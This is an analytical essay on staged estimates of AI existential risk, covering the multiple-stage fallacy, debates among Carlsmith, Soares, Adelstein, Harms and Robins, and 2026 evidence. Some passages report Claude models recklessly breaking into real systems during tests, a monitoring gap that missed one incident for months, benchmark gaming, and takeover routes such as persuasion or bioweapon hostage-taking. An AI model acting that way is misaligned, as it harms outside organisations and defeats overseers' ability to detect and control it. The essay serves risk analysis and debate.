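In this case the error *raises* the estimate of risk, because the stages are requirements for survival. The forecaster has ignored the evidence that surviving the earlier years would provide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that superintelligence is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 10% chance of killing everyone each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example. After ten safe years the annual risk is below 0.4%, and after fifty it is below 0.01%. The total risk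 for the century is 10%.

The example shows what can go wrong, but Adelstein didn't get his numbers this way. He made the remark about the outside view while explaining why he didn't defer more to well-informed people with higher estimates. To show that his five numbers are wrong, a critic has to go through them, as Harms did.

### After default training has failed

The second and third steps are the hardest test of whether Adelstein conditioned his estimates properly. He used "alignment by default" to mean that roughly the methods developers use now would produce a superintelligence that doesn't kill or disempower everyone. He called these methods reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. He thought they had a 70% chance of being enough, and that if they weren't, better methods had a 70% chance of solving the problem.

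Together, the two numbers imply a 70% chance that alignment is easy enough for default training, a 21% chance that it is too hard for default training but not for better methods, and a 9% chance that it is too hard for both. Someone could coherently hold this view because they think developers will be careless by default but could do much better if they had to.

But the failure of default training would also be evidence against many of the better methods, because it might mean that good behaviour in weak systems doesn't carry over to strong ones, or that people can't distinguish good behaviour from pretence. So the third number should be lower than it would have been before the failure, and 70% is reasonable only if Adelstein started well above it or based his optimism on things the failure wouldn't affect.

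Harms argued that several of the reasons Adelstein gave for the third step belonged to the second. They include directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many environments so that its friendliness generalises. By the third step, Harms wrote, "we already know" that using RLHF in this way didn't work. Adelstein also hoped to catch scheming by reading the AI's written reasoning, testing it in fake environments and building a lie detector. Harms asked how noticing the problem would solve it. More training might only teach the AI to look better, and if the discovery frightened people into shutting the AI down, Adelstein counts that escape at the fourth step.

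This is the strongest part of Harms's reply, because he identifies a particular step and explains why its number is too high. The commenter 1a3orn later pointed out that Adelstein had probably used "RLHF" as shorthand for current alignment methods in general. Harms admitted that he should have checked, and that much of his attack on RLHF at the second step might fail. Another commenter thought Adelstein's usage was inconsistent and Harms's reading reasonable. If 1a3orn is right, though, the second step covers more methods and fewer remain untried at the third, which strengthens this part of Harms's reply.

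Adelstein's best remaining reason is that AI could do much of the alignment research. He expects a period of years in which AI systems can help with alignment but aren't yet dangerous, and he thinks people could check their work. Harms replied that an alignment plan has to hold everywhere, so understanding most of it isn't enough, just as understanding 90% of a proof doesn't make the theorem probably true. He also quoted Yudkowsky's observation that for ten years people couldn't decide whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, although both were human and honest. Any solution would also have to be found in time and applied to every AI that matters, including those whose developers are racing and don't want to pay for it.

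Research by AI could still produce methods quite unlike those that failed, so the third step, the chance that better methods work, shouldn't fall to zero. Lowering it from 70% to 50% would raise Adelstein's total from 2.6% to 4.3%, and lowering it to zero would raise the total to 8.6%.

Harms suggested merging the two steps, each with a 70% chance of success, into one with a 91% chance. This wouldn't change the product, but Adelstein would have to ask himself whether he is 91% sure that people will align superintelligence by one means or another. Someone who is comfortable giving each step 70% might not be that confident about the two combined.

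Adelstein's last step contains a smaller error of the same kind. He gave a 20% chance that a superintelligence couldn't defeat humanity, partly because it might need to run experiments that it couldn't hide. But if the fourth step has happened, people have either seen no warning or failed to act on one, so the AI may not need to hide them. His other reason, that there may be no cheap technology for killing everyone, doesn't depend on secrecy. Harms replied separately that AIs could win with ordinary robots and guns, or by persuading people to hand over power. Raising this step's probability to 100% would increase the total only to 3.2%.

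### Routes missing from the five steps

Harms also said that the list leaves out some ways to lose. People could misuse an aligned superintelligence, and humanity could gradually lose power to AI systems that outcompete it. There are also dangers that nobody has thought of.

Adelstein's 2.6% covers only misalignment. He estimated the risk from misuse separately, at about 8%. Harms thought misuse should count, because the claim in the book's title is that everyone dies, whatever the cause. In a footnote, he conceded that this was close to defending a bold claim by retreating to an easier one, since the book's argument is mostly that AI will pursue goals of its own. If the two risks don't overlap, Adelstein's figures add up to about 10.6%.

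A more serious gap is that Adelstein's list has no step for a catastrophe in the worlds he counts as safe. He accepted Harms's paraphrase of the second step, in which "the large majority" of powerful AIs end up aligned. Harms pointed out that one power-hungry exception might be enough to cause a catastrophe if it could hold humanity hostage with a weapon such as an engineered organism. On Adelstein's numbers, there is an 82% chance that people build superintelligence and align it, by default or with better methods. A 5% chance of catastrophe in those worlds would add about four percentage points, more than his whole estimate. Harms gave no probability for this, so it is unclear how much to add.

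Some recent staged estimates do include a second route. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI risk and economic growth, uses the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it takes over. A takeover ends well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, so the formula adds two paths to doom. Both require a takeover, so the formula leaves out extinction through misuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) is more careful because it multiplies probabilities for one specified kind of catastrophe, then adds a separate term for permanent losses that happen without that catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Dropping that term requires explicitly assuming that it is zero.

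### The objections that concern AI

Harms's other objections are about how AI behaves and how people would respond to it. The table shows how far each objection could move the 2.6% estimate if Harms were completely right about the step in question and Adelstein's other numbers stayed the same.

| Objection | Method or facts | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| The case for better methods reuses methods that have failed | Method | 8.6% |
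| The AI no longer needs to hide its experiments | Method | 3.2% |
| Default training won't produce aligned AI | Facts | 8.6% |
| People won't shut AI down after a near miss | Mostly facts | 6.5% |

Accepting both objections about method in full would raise the total to 10.8%, and treating every step after the second as certain would raise it to 27%. To get a higher number from this list, Harms has to win the argument about default training, a step that comes too early for faulty conditioning to affect its estimate much.

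Adelstein's main evidence for default training was that present models are "nice and friendly". Harms disagreed, citing Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, xAI's Grok, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic after training on human approval. Adelstein then told him that the models were better described as lacking agency than as nice. Harms thinks that no existing model is aligned and that they look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. Both men would predict good behaviour from a weak model, so it can't settle much between them.

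They also disagree about what training instils. Adelstein quoted an example from the book's online resources, in which an AI trained to paint a barn red might come to care about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, all of which accompanied success in training. He answered that developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and train for friendly behaviour in many different settings. Harms found some hope in this but doubted that developers would look far enough ahead. He imagined a digital copy of a human that edits itself until it wants only to earn money as an accountant. Almost nothing in a model's training deals with how to treat such a being, just as nothing in human evolution dealt with condoms.

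1a3orn thought that Harms was setting the standard too high, and that a model only has to act well in its role and avoid irrecoverable mistakes, not solve all of ethics. Harms agreed that a model needn't be perfect, but he wanted a higher standard than human goodness for systems that might acquire a lot of power.

On shutdowns, Adelstein thought the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise, might be enough to bring a ban. Harms replied that some AIs were already knowingly committing crimes. He expected that after something like an AI-made bioweapon, governments would be more likely to stop civilian research and race one another with state projects.

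He also broke the shutdown into five requirements: the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He then argued that 60% was far too high by quoting Adelstein's own sentence about five steps at 80% each, which gives a one-in-three chance.

Harms's estimate here is also staged, and it has the weaknesses he had complained about. The five requirements all depend on how alarming the AI's behaviour is, since a disaster bad enough to unite governments would be hard to miss and would strengthen support for a lasting ban. Conditioning each requirement on the earlier ones should therefore give more than a third from the same starting numbers. Even a third would raise Adelstein's total only to 4.4%.

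Harms would have preferred two steps: people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and if they do build it, things might be fine anyway. The first step includes bans, which MIRI hopes for, so Harms didn't think the chance of a ban counted against the book. Regrouping Adelstein's numbers this way makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't reduce it. It gives an 85% chance that people build superintelligence and keep it, and a 3% chance of catastrophe if they do. Harms thinks anyone who goes below 5% for the second number is "either overconfident or uninformed".

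### The debate with Shapira, and Robins's revision

Adelstein corrected some points in his review when Harms raised them, but he doesn't seem to have published a reply. He did answer the charge in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates from 10 February 2026. Its host, Liron Shapira, puts the chance of doom at 50% and spent about seven minutes on the multiple-stage fallacy. He and Adelstein agreed that a global pause in AI development might be necessary. Shapira later commented under Harms's post that he had warned Adelstein about the fallacy but, unlike Harms, hadn't managed to pin down the problem with his stages.

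Liam Robins had published a similar total, 3.38%, in June 2025, but his stages didn't make it low. He worked through Shapira's "Doom Train", a list of eleven claims that could each stop the argument for catastrophe, and got 37.5%. Under Soares's formula, a list that long should have given well under 1%. Robins got a higher figure because he gave very low probabilities to claims he found implausible, such as the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence.

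He thought 37.5% was far too high, so he divided it by 11 for three other reasons: past predictions of doom had failed, superforecasters gave much lower numbers, and AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. He called these discounts Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor applies to the odds, not the probability. Applied to the odds, the same discounts would have given about 5%.

The discounts also overlapped. Superforecasters presumably knew about the failed predictions and the insiders' apparent calm, so once Robins had adjusted for the superforecasters' opinion, the other two reasons should have counted for much less. This resembles the conditioning error in a staged estimate, but it affected the adjustments made after the stages.

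Robins went from about 3% to 8% in a debate with Shapira, in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, written in 2026, he called his earlier approach to the discounts a mistake. His stages now gave 42.22%, less than five points more than before. He dropped two of the discounts and replaced the third with a weighted average, giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

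60% × 0.88% + 40% × 42.22% = 17.42%

He admitted that the 60% was largely arbitrary. The superforecasters' question was also about an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is broader than extinction but excludes a bloodless takeover.

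## Whether events since 2021 show that the estimate was badly reasoned

Carlsmith finished his report in April 2021, about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Some pessimists now not only disagree with his 5% estimate but also think later events have made it obvious that the reasoning behind it was bad.

### The premise Yudkowsky picked out

In August 2025 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He defined moderates as people who try to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures, and radicals as people who want much larger policy changes. He thought the radicals often became sloppy and repeated their side's slogans, but added that this wasn't a strong reason to believe the moderates were right.

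Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the moderates at Open Philanthropy had believed things that even outsiders could now see were nuts. His two examples were Ajeya Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 for highly capable AI and Carlsmith's 5%, which he said involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". He thought people had accepted numbers like these because they sounded moderate and didn't make anyone uncomfortable at social gatherings.

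Another commenter, apparently Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt, replied that this was false as stated. Carlsmith's 80% was the chance of *strong incentives* to build *APS systems*, assuming such systems were feasible. People may try to build things without a strong incentive, and an AI agent can fall well short of an APS system. Yudkowsky accepted the correction and said he had been posting from his phone.

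The commenter put the premise at 90%, or perhaps 95% on further thought. Someone else in the thread thought even 90% was too low and offered to bet, suggesting that spending of a billion dollars a year should count as a strong incentive. The commenter had a much higher bar in mind, and was also considering incentives at the time APS systems become feasible. By then, some other kind of AI might be more competitive but narrowly miss the definition of APS, for instance because it didn't model what it would gain from power. Carlsmith's report gives little guidance on what makes an incentive strong, so some of this disagreement was about wording.

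The correction didn't amount to a defence of the report. The commenter agreed that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and gave an omitted route as the example: AI could easily take over even if nobody had strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith's numbers put a limit on how much this could matter. They imply a 9.9% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible and the incentives are strong. If catastrophe were just as likely without the incentives, the total would be

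65% × 9.9% = 6.4%

Raising the incentives premise to 100% gives the same answer as dropping it. Whether Carlsmith was too doubtful about the incentives or wrong to require them, the mistake would have lowered his estimate by about 1.3 percentage points, unless weak incentives somehow make catastrophe more likely.

### The estimate with the early premises settled

By December 2026 the first two premises are hard to doubt. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". AI companies are also racing one another to build systems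 that plan and act.

The table shows what happens to Carlsmith's total as one treats more of his premises as certain and leaves the others alone.

| Premises set to 100% | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Incentives | 6.4% |
| Feasibility and incentives | 9.9% |
| Feasibility, incentives and alignment | 24.7% |
| All but disempowerment and its being a catastrophe | 38% |

Conceding timelines and incentives to Yudkowsky entirely, by setting the first two premises to 100%, therefore less than doubles Carlsmith's estimate. With the same change, Soares's off-the-cuff numbers for the six premises give 81%. His total was about 13 times Carlsmith's in 2021, and with the change made to both estimates it would still be about eight times as high.

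The fact that the two early premises came true is also fairly weak evidence about whom to trust on the later ones. Soares gave the two a joint probability of 85% and Carlsmith gave them 52%, so the outcome favours Soares by a factor of about 1.6. Someone who had put a 20% chance on Soares's view and 80% on Carlsmith's should move to 29% and 71%.

That calculation uses only the 2070 deadline, and feasibility so much earlier is a bigger surprise for someone with longer timelines. But both men had allowed for that possibility. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares wrote that news of a group on the brink of AGI might come in 10 or 20 years, or in only two. Carlsmith doubted it would come in two, especially for a system that could easily kill everyone with nanotechnology. He was sympathetic to the idea that five years wouldn't be very shocking, mainly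 in worlds where scaling up systems like GPT-3 works.

Someone with Carlsmith's 2021 numbers would be more worried today, but that isn't evidence that the 2021 estimate was a mistake. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith borrowed an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and you think one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. You should expect to see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%, even though you will probably survive. The rise from 5.1% to 9.9% is of the same kind, and anyone who accepted all six of Carlsmith's numbers was already committed to it.

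### Misaligned behaviour in tests

Evidence about alignment could move the estimate further. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, all in tests from the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

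The models' recklessness is some evidence that alignment is hard, because their developer puts a lot of effort into alignment. But the models were doing a task people had set them, without the cyber safeguards that released models have. Carlsmith's alignment premise is about systems that would seek power in ways nobody intended and still look attractive to deploy. A model that hid its aims until release would be much better evidence for that premise.

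Carlsmith had expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems, so how the incidents were found also matters. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which was discovered in August while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else of similar severity. The checks eventually worked, but a real break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

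This episode slightly favors Soares over Carlsmith. In 2021 Soares predicted that the final stage of AI development would be a mess, quite plausibly as crazy as running an AGI "on internet-connected computers, unfettered". Accidentally connecting a test to the internet is a mild version of that. But Carlsmith hadn't said such scenarios were unlikely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The case for this rating is a kind of staged argument in words. For example, the report concludes that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone knowing, and that if one were, people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Strong hidden abilities could undermine both claims, because they would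 make a model better both at passing the alignment tests and at getting around the safeguards. Anthropic argues separately that such abilities are unlikely, and lists the chance that it is wrong about them among the limitations.

METR assessed this section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it didn't remove anything.

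METR's review counts somewhat against the view that practical alignment is turning out to be easy, because METR could have relied on alignment training if it were clearly working. The review is weaker evidence that alignment is hard, because failing to rule out misalignment is different from finding it. Misalignment is difficult to rule out because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to seize control, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to game the benchmark.

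That bears on the second half of Carlsmith's premise, that a misaligned system can look good enough to deploy. Soares imagined developers finding that their AI was drawing up plans to kill all humans, and retraining it until it no longer seemed to. He expected this to remove only the appearance of the behaviour. Carlsmith thought that the head of an AI company who saw such a plan would react much more strongly, but he was less sure about subtler signs of bad intent. Developers have so far had to deal with the subtler signs, and the weakness of the benchmarks makes Soares's worry about retraining more plausible.

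A low risk that depends on limited capabilities may not last. In November, METR published a second assessment, for which it had much more access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's claims about AI that automates AI research. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Soares had told Carlsmith that the endgame begins once AI contributes significantly to AI progress, and that it might last three months or three years. If progress does speed up that much, several of Carlsmith's later probabilities should rise together.

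Carlsmith can also point out that he was right to expect people to spend years working with systems advanced enough to provide real data about alignment, deploying them in limited ways and cutting back their reach when something went wrong. He thought it misleading to imagine someone pressing a "big red deploy button" with almost no idea what would happen. The incidents and reviews gave developers the kind of data he meant, without a catastrophe.

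On balance, the evidence favours a figure above 40% for the alignment premise, but it can't support a particular one. If feasibility and incentives are treated as certain, a figure of 60% for alignment would make the total 14.8%.

### Responses to warning shots

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about how people would respond to a serious AI failure. If such a failure served as a warning shot, Soares expected civilization to "squander it completely". He thought it probably wouldn't weaken the institutional inertia behind AI research even slightly, partly because researchers could easily say that the system had made its mistake only because it was too stupid. Carlsmith didn't expect people to respond to a vivid disaster by making the next system smarter, and he thought the public might react very strongly even to small accidents.

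Both were mainly thinking of failures far more destructive than the break-ins of 2026, but these smaller incidents still had some effect. Cotra wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, after a wave of misalignment incidents. Together with faster AI progress, the incidents had also persuaded a number of researchers and company leaders that the danger of losing control of AI was urgent enough to justify slowing its development soon. This is a stronger response than Soares's prediction would suggest.

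The best-known delay is less relevant than it looks because it wasn't a response to a warning shot. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. But he wrote, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that no safety incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay. The delay is still evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up part of its lead for safety, which is surprising if developers are backed into corners, as Soares describes. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover misuse.

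Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much a six-week delay is worth. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction. But his group, the AI Futures Project, estimated with a model that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

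Governments have taken some small steps. Amodei mentions a hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents, and a White House accord that recommends measures similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside the companies. Soares had written that civilization seemed "categorically incapable" of the huge coordinated effort needed to gain more time for alignment. A hotline falls far short of such an effort, so he could accept that these steps happened without changing his mind.

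Premise 5, on disempowerment, assumes that a trillion dollars of damage has already occurred, so only a disaster of that size would test it directly. Even a much better response to smaller incidents would be little evidence about it. If people learn from those incidents and fix the problems, damage on that scale becomes less likely, which lowers the probability of the damage premise, premise 4. Suppose the reactions of 2026 justify cutting that probability from 65% to 50%. If the first two premises are treated as certain, the total falls from 9.9% to 7.6%, even though the probability of premise 5 may not have changed.

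### Whether the mistake was visible at the time

Yudkowsky's comment led to an argument about hindsight. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended him by distinguishing between merely turning out to be wrong and being wrong in a way that reveals a bad method of thinking. He compared the second case to a published proof for which somebody finds a counterexample years later. Mathematicians go back and discover a faulty step, which anyone who examined the right line could have spotted before the counterexample appeared. Wentworth thought it was useful to ask why nobody had noticed, and Yudkowsky answered that people had been selecting for conclusions that sounded moderate.

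Another commenter replied that "it was obvious" shouldn't count as evidence, because of hindsight bias. This commenter would credit people for correct predictions, but not give them extra credit for saying afterwards that everyone should have known. Someone who found the question confusing in 2020 and then learned the answer hasn't discovered a new argument, and will be tempted to revise the memory of having been unsure. A third participant wanted to give some extra credit to people who had said in advance that a claim was *obviously* false.

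Wentworth is right that an error in reasoning can exist before anyone notices it. But his comparison requires a counterexample and a faulty line. Nothing since 2021 establishes that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is well above 5%, so there is no counterexample yet. A premise coming true doesn't show that someone was wrong to give it a 65% or 80% chance. Yudkowsky misremembered the line he offered as faulty.

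The pessimists can point to predictions they made in advance. Soares objected to the 5% in 2021, before the recent progress, and gave numbers of his own. Yudkowsky wrote in the same year that his behaviour seemed to imply a median for AGI well before 2050. One commenter in the thread wasn't impressed by Yudkowsky's prediction, arguing that if his median was 2040, he gave AGI by that date a 50% chance where Cotra's forecast gave it about 25%, a small difference in a field this uncertain. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had made a major misprediction himself, by expecting AI to go from almost no ability at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months.

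The best evidence that the mistake was visible comes from Carlsmith. In his 2023 essay he says he realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low, and his explanation doesn't depend on any new fact about AI. He had put 65% on APS systems by 2070, so his 5% implied that, once they existed, he would see about an 8% chance of catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that outstripped humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than that.

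This closely resembles the mistake that Yudkowsky had described in 2016, when he guessed that imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than living through one. Carlsmith illustrates it with a person who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". From a distance, that person puts the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't:

80% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 18%

But if the person would in fact jump to 50% on meeting the scary model, the estimate today should be

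80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

Everything about GPT-6 is the same in both sums. Carlsmith compares the first answer to that of a young man going off to war who says he expects the trenches to be terrible but hasn't grasped what that means.

Carlsmith also considers an objection based on fear of flying. Someone with this phobia knows they will feel close to death once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk beforehand. Carlsmith thinks AI is different because his future self will know much more about it, but he calls this a judgment call. So his correction doesn't quite identify an error the way one can in a proof, and a reader who thinks fear of AI is more like fear of flying could keep the 8%.

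Carlsmith applies the same discipline to pessimists. If someone's estimates are consistent, there is at most a 50% chance that their probability for something will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. A person who is 99.99% sure of doom must therefore be at least 99% sure of never dropping to 99%. Carlsmith also objects to people who accept evidence from events when it is alarming but insist on abstract arguments when it is comforting. By that standard, anyone who is worried by the Claude models' recklessness should take some reassurance from their lack of concealment.

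### Pressure to sound moderate, and selection for worry

Yudkowsky's explanation for the 5% had a precedent. In the 2021 forum discussion of Carlsmith's draft, Rob Bensinger described a pattern he thought he had seen in a fair number of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money or careers. In his account, they start with a reasonable sense of how serious the danger is, but worry that quoting a figure like 25% or 70% will make them look like crackpots. So they look for a way to justify a figure between 1% and 10%, which lets them say that disaster is unlikely but the risk is still important enough to work on.

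Bensinger didn't know whether the pattern applied to Carlsmith, and he admitted that it was rude to begin a conversation by psychologizing. His main example was 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that in 2017 put the chance of a severe AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%. He believed that most AI safety specialists at the time would have put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

Carlsmith's original figure falls in the middle of that range, and social pressure may have helped put it there. But he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, half a year before the "ChatGPT Moment" that Yudkowsky treats as the point when such numbers stopped sounding moderate. Someone mainly concerned with looking respectable would have had little reason to raise it then. Carlsmith had also told Bensinger that he saw a danger of giving low numbers to avoid seeming alarmist and a danger of giving high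 ones to be on the safe side, and that he had tried to avoid both.

Selection may have the opposite effect. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone are more likely to take up AI safety as a career, so a survey of the field will overrepresent them. Carlsmith had already given this as a reason for caution about his own circle, and he repeated the point when Bensinger appealed to specialists' views.

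Another participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that even this doesn't settle which way to adjust. If everyone's estimate is the truth plus random error, the people who join the field will tend to be those who overestimated the risk, and others should adjust the field's estimates down. But if some people are quicker to notice a real danger, the field will have attracted them first, and their higher estimates will be more accurate.

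## Whether the two sides differ over method or over premises

In a 2021 forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI suspected that Carlsmith's method was at fault. His initial guess at the "methodological crux" between them was the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that someone who works hard at studying a true claim shouldn't end up 94% confident that it is false, and a miss that large suggested to him that the method itself had gone wrong.

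Carlsmith didn't think this followed. He imagined a man called Bob who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Even if Bob is right this time, the available evidence may look the same as it would if he were wrong, and a sensible person will still bet against him. So a sound method can sometimes give a true claim a low probability.

A participant called Ben shared Bensinger's suspicion. He thought the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached his most important conclusions by examining one simple argument from many angles, and he couldn't recall Bostrom ever giving a number to each of six steps. Carlsmith answered that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes a many-step argument, from a fast take-off to one system's decisive advantage, and from failed alignment to power-seeking. Bostrom didn't assign probabilities to the steps, so readers can't tell how likely he thought the outcome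 was.

Carlsmith expected most people who strongly disagreed with his total to dispute his premises, and perhaps some to stress catastrophes that the premises don't cover. He doubted that these critics would roughly accept his probability for each premise and object only to the practice of assigning and combining such probabilities.

Bensinger's own position fits that prediction. He put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 95% if two conditions hold, and he thought both were likely to. The first is that the earliest AI systems to match top human thinkers in at least two largely unrelated sciences, such as particle physics and organic chemistry, are about as opaque as GPT-3. The second is that nothing has upended the world order before those systems arrive. This is a staged estimate with few stages, and it differs from Carlsmith's mainly because of the 95% figure.

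### Where the gap lies

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave his own probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, so readers can see which premises account for the difference between his total and Carlsmith's.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's number divided by Carlsmith's | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 10% |
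| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 9% |
| Alignment | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 31% |
| A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 2% |
| **Total** | **5.1%** | **69%** | **13.4** | **100%** |

The shares can't be measured in percentage points, because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together and the gain from changing one depends on the others. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's number for alignment and changed nothing else, his total would rise from 5.1% to 11.6%, a gain of about six points. If he had already adopted Soares's other five numbers, the same change would raise his total from 31% to 69%, a gain of 38 points. In both cases the change multiplies the total by 2.25. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the share for alignment is the logarithm of 2.25 divided by the logarithm of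 13.4. Calculated this way, a premise's share doesn't depend on the order in which the numbers are changed.

The alignment and disempowerment premises account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. Carlsmith's total would be 27% if he adopted Soares's numbers for those two alone, but 13% if he adopted them only for the other four.

The shares are approximate, partly because Soares wasn't judging quite the same systems. He substituted his own idea of an AI worth worrying about, one that can reason deeply enough to develop something like nanotechnology. He acknowledged that this might explain some of the apparent disagreement and might move some of it from one premise to another.

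### The disputes behind the two largest shares

The alignment premise depends heavily on how much time people will have. Soares said he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, and most of the survival probability in his estimate came from the chance that people would have more time than he expected. He thought alignment would take longer than the period between the first sufficiently capable system and the first unsafe deployment. He thought the hope that alignment would be easy sounded like "maybe my code won't have bugs".

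Carlsmith expected the period to be longer. He predicted a significant delay between developing a system and using it at scale, as with self-driving cars and electricity, and he didn't think the military would give control of its nuclear weapons to the first advanced AI it acquired. He attributed most of this delay to regulation, bureaucracy and fear of new technology, so the delay doesn't require AI developers to be unusually careful.

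Carlsmith also thought alignment might be fairly easy, because AI systems may do what people train them to do. Soares answered that evolution selected humans very hard for reproduction, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith didn't consider this strong evidence, since AI developers would be intelligently trying to prevent such a mismatch and evolution wasn't.

On disempowerment, the main factual question is how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. Soares argued that getting 90% of the way to understanding how a nanomachine would work doesn't produce a machine with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith pointed out that flying also differs sharply from not flying, yet the first aeroplanes could travel only hundreds of feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. But he found it plausible that a model ten times larger than the last could think much better. He asked how Soares's pessimism would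 change if take-off were slower, or if there were a bigger gap between general intelligence and the ability to build lethal nanotechnology, and he expected assumptions like these to be an important source of disagreement.

If capability grows gradually, the result depends on whether institutions respond to the failures along the way. Soares expected the last stage of AI development to resemble the war in *Catch-22*, where everyone is fumbling, rather than the war in *Saving Private Ryan*, where people do their duty. He cited the 2016 elections and the response to Covid-19 as evidence. Carlsmith agreed that these were instructive, but he thought the world was more competent than Soares did. He suggested turning the disagreement into specific predictions, such as what people would do if they saw an AI trying to kill someone.

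These questions are about the premises, not about how to multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith attributed the disagreement to his giving more weight than Soares to the hopeful answer on many separate variables, including timelines, the ease of alignment, the speed of take-off and people's ability to correct mistakes. He therefore substantially doubted several premises that Soares put above 90%, "and this adds up". An Alignment Newsletter summary listed three disagreements about AI and one about method, though its author found it hard to turn Soares's points on timelines and alignment into concrete disagreements with the report.

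### Why the pessimists can accept all this

The pessimists' best answer is that the charge was always about how people arrive at the numbers they multiply, not about the multiplying, which Yudkowsky recommends in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Someone who hedges may write 60% for a premise that should get 90%, and someone who doesn't fully condition on the earlier premises may write 40% for one that should get 80%. Either mistake produces a low number for a premise, as an honest disagreement about that premise would.

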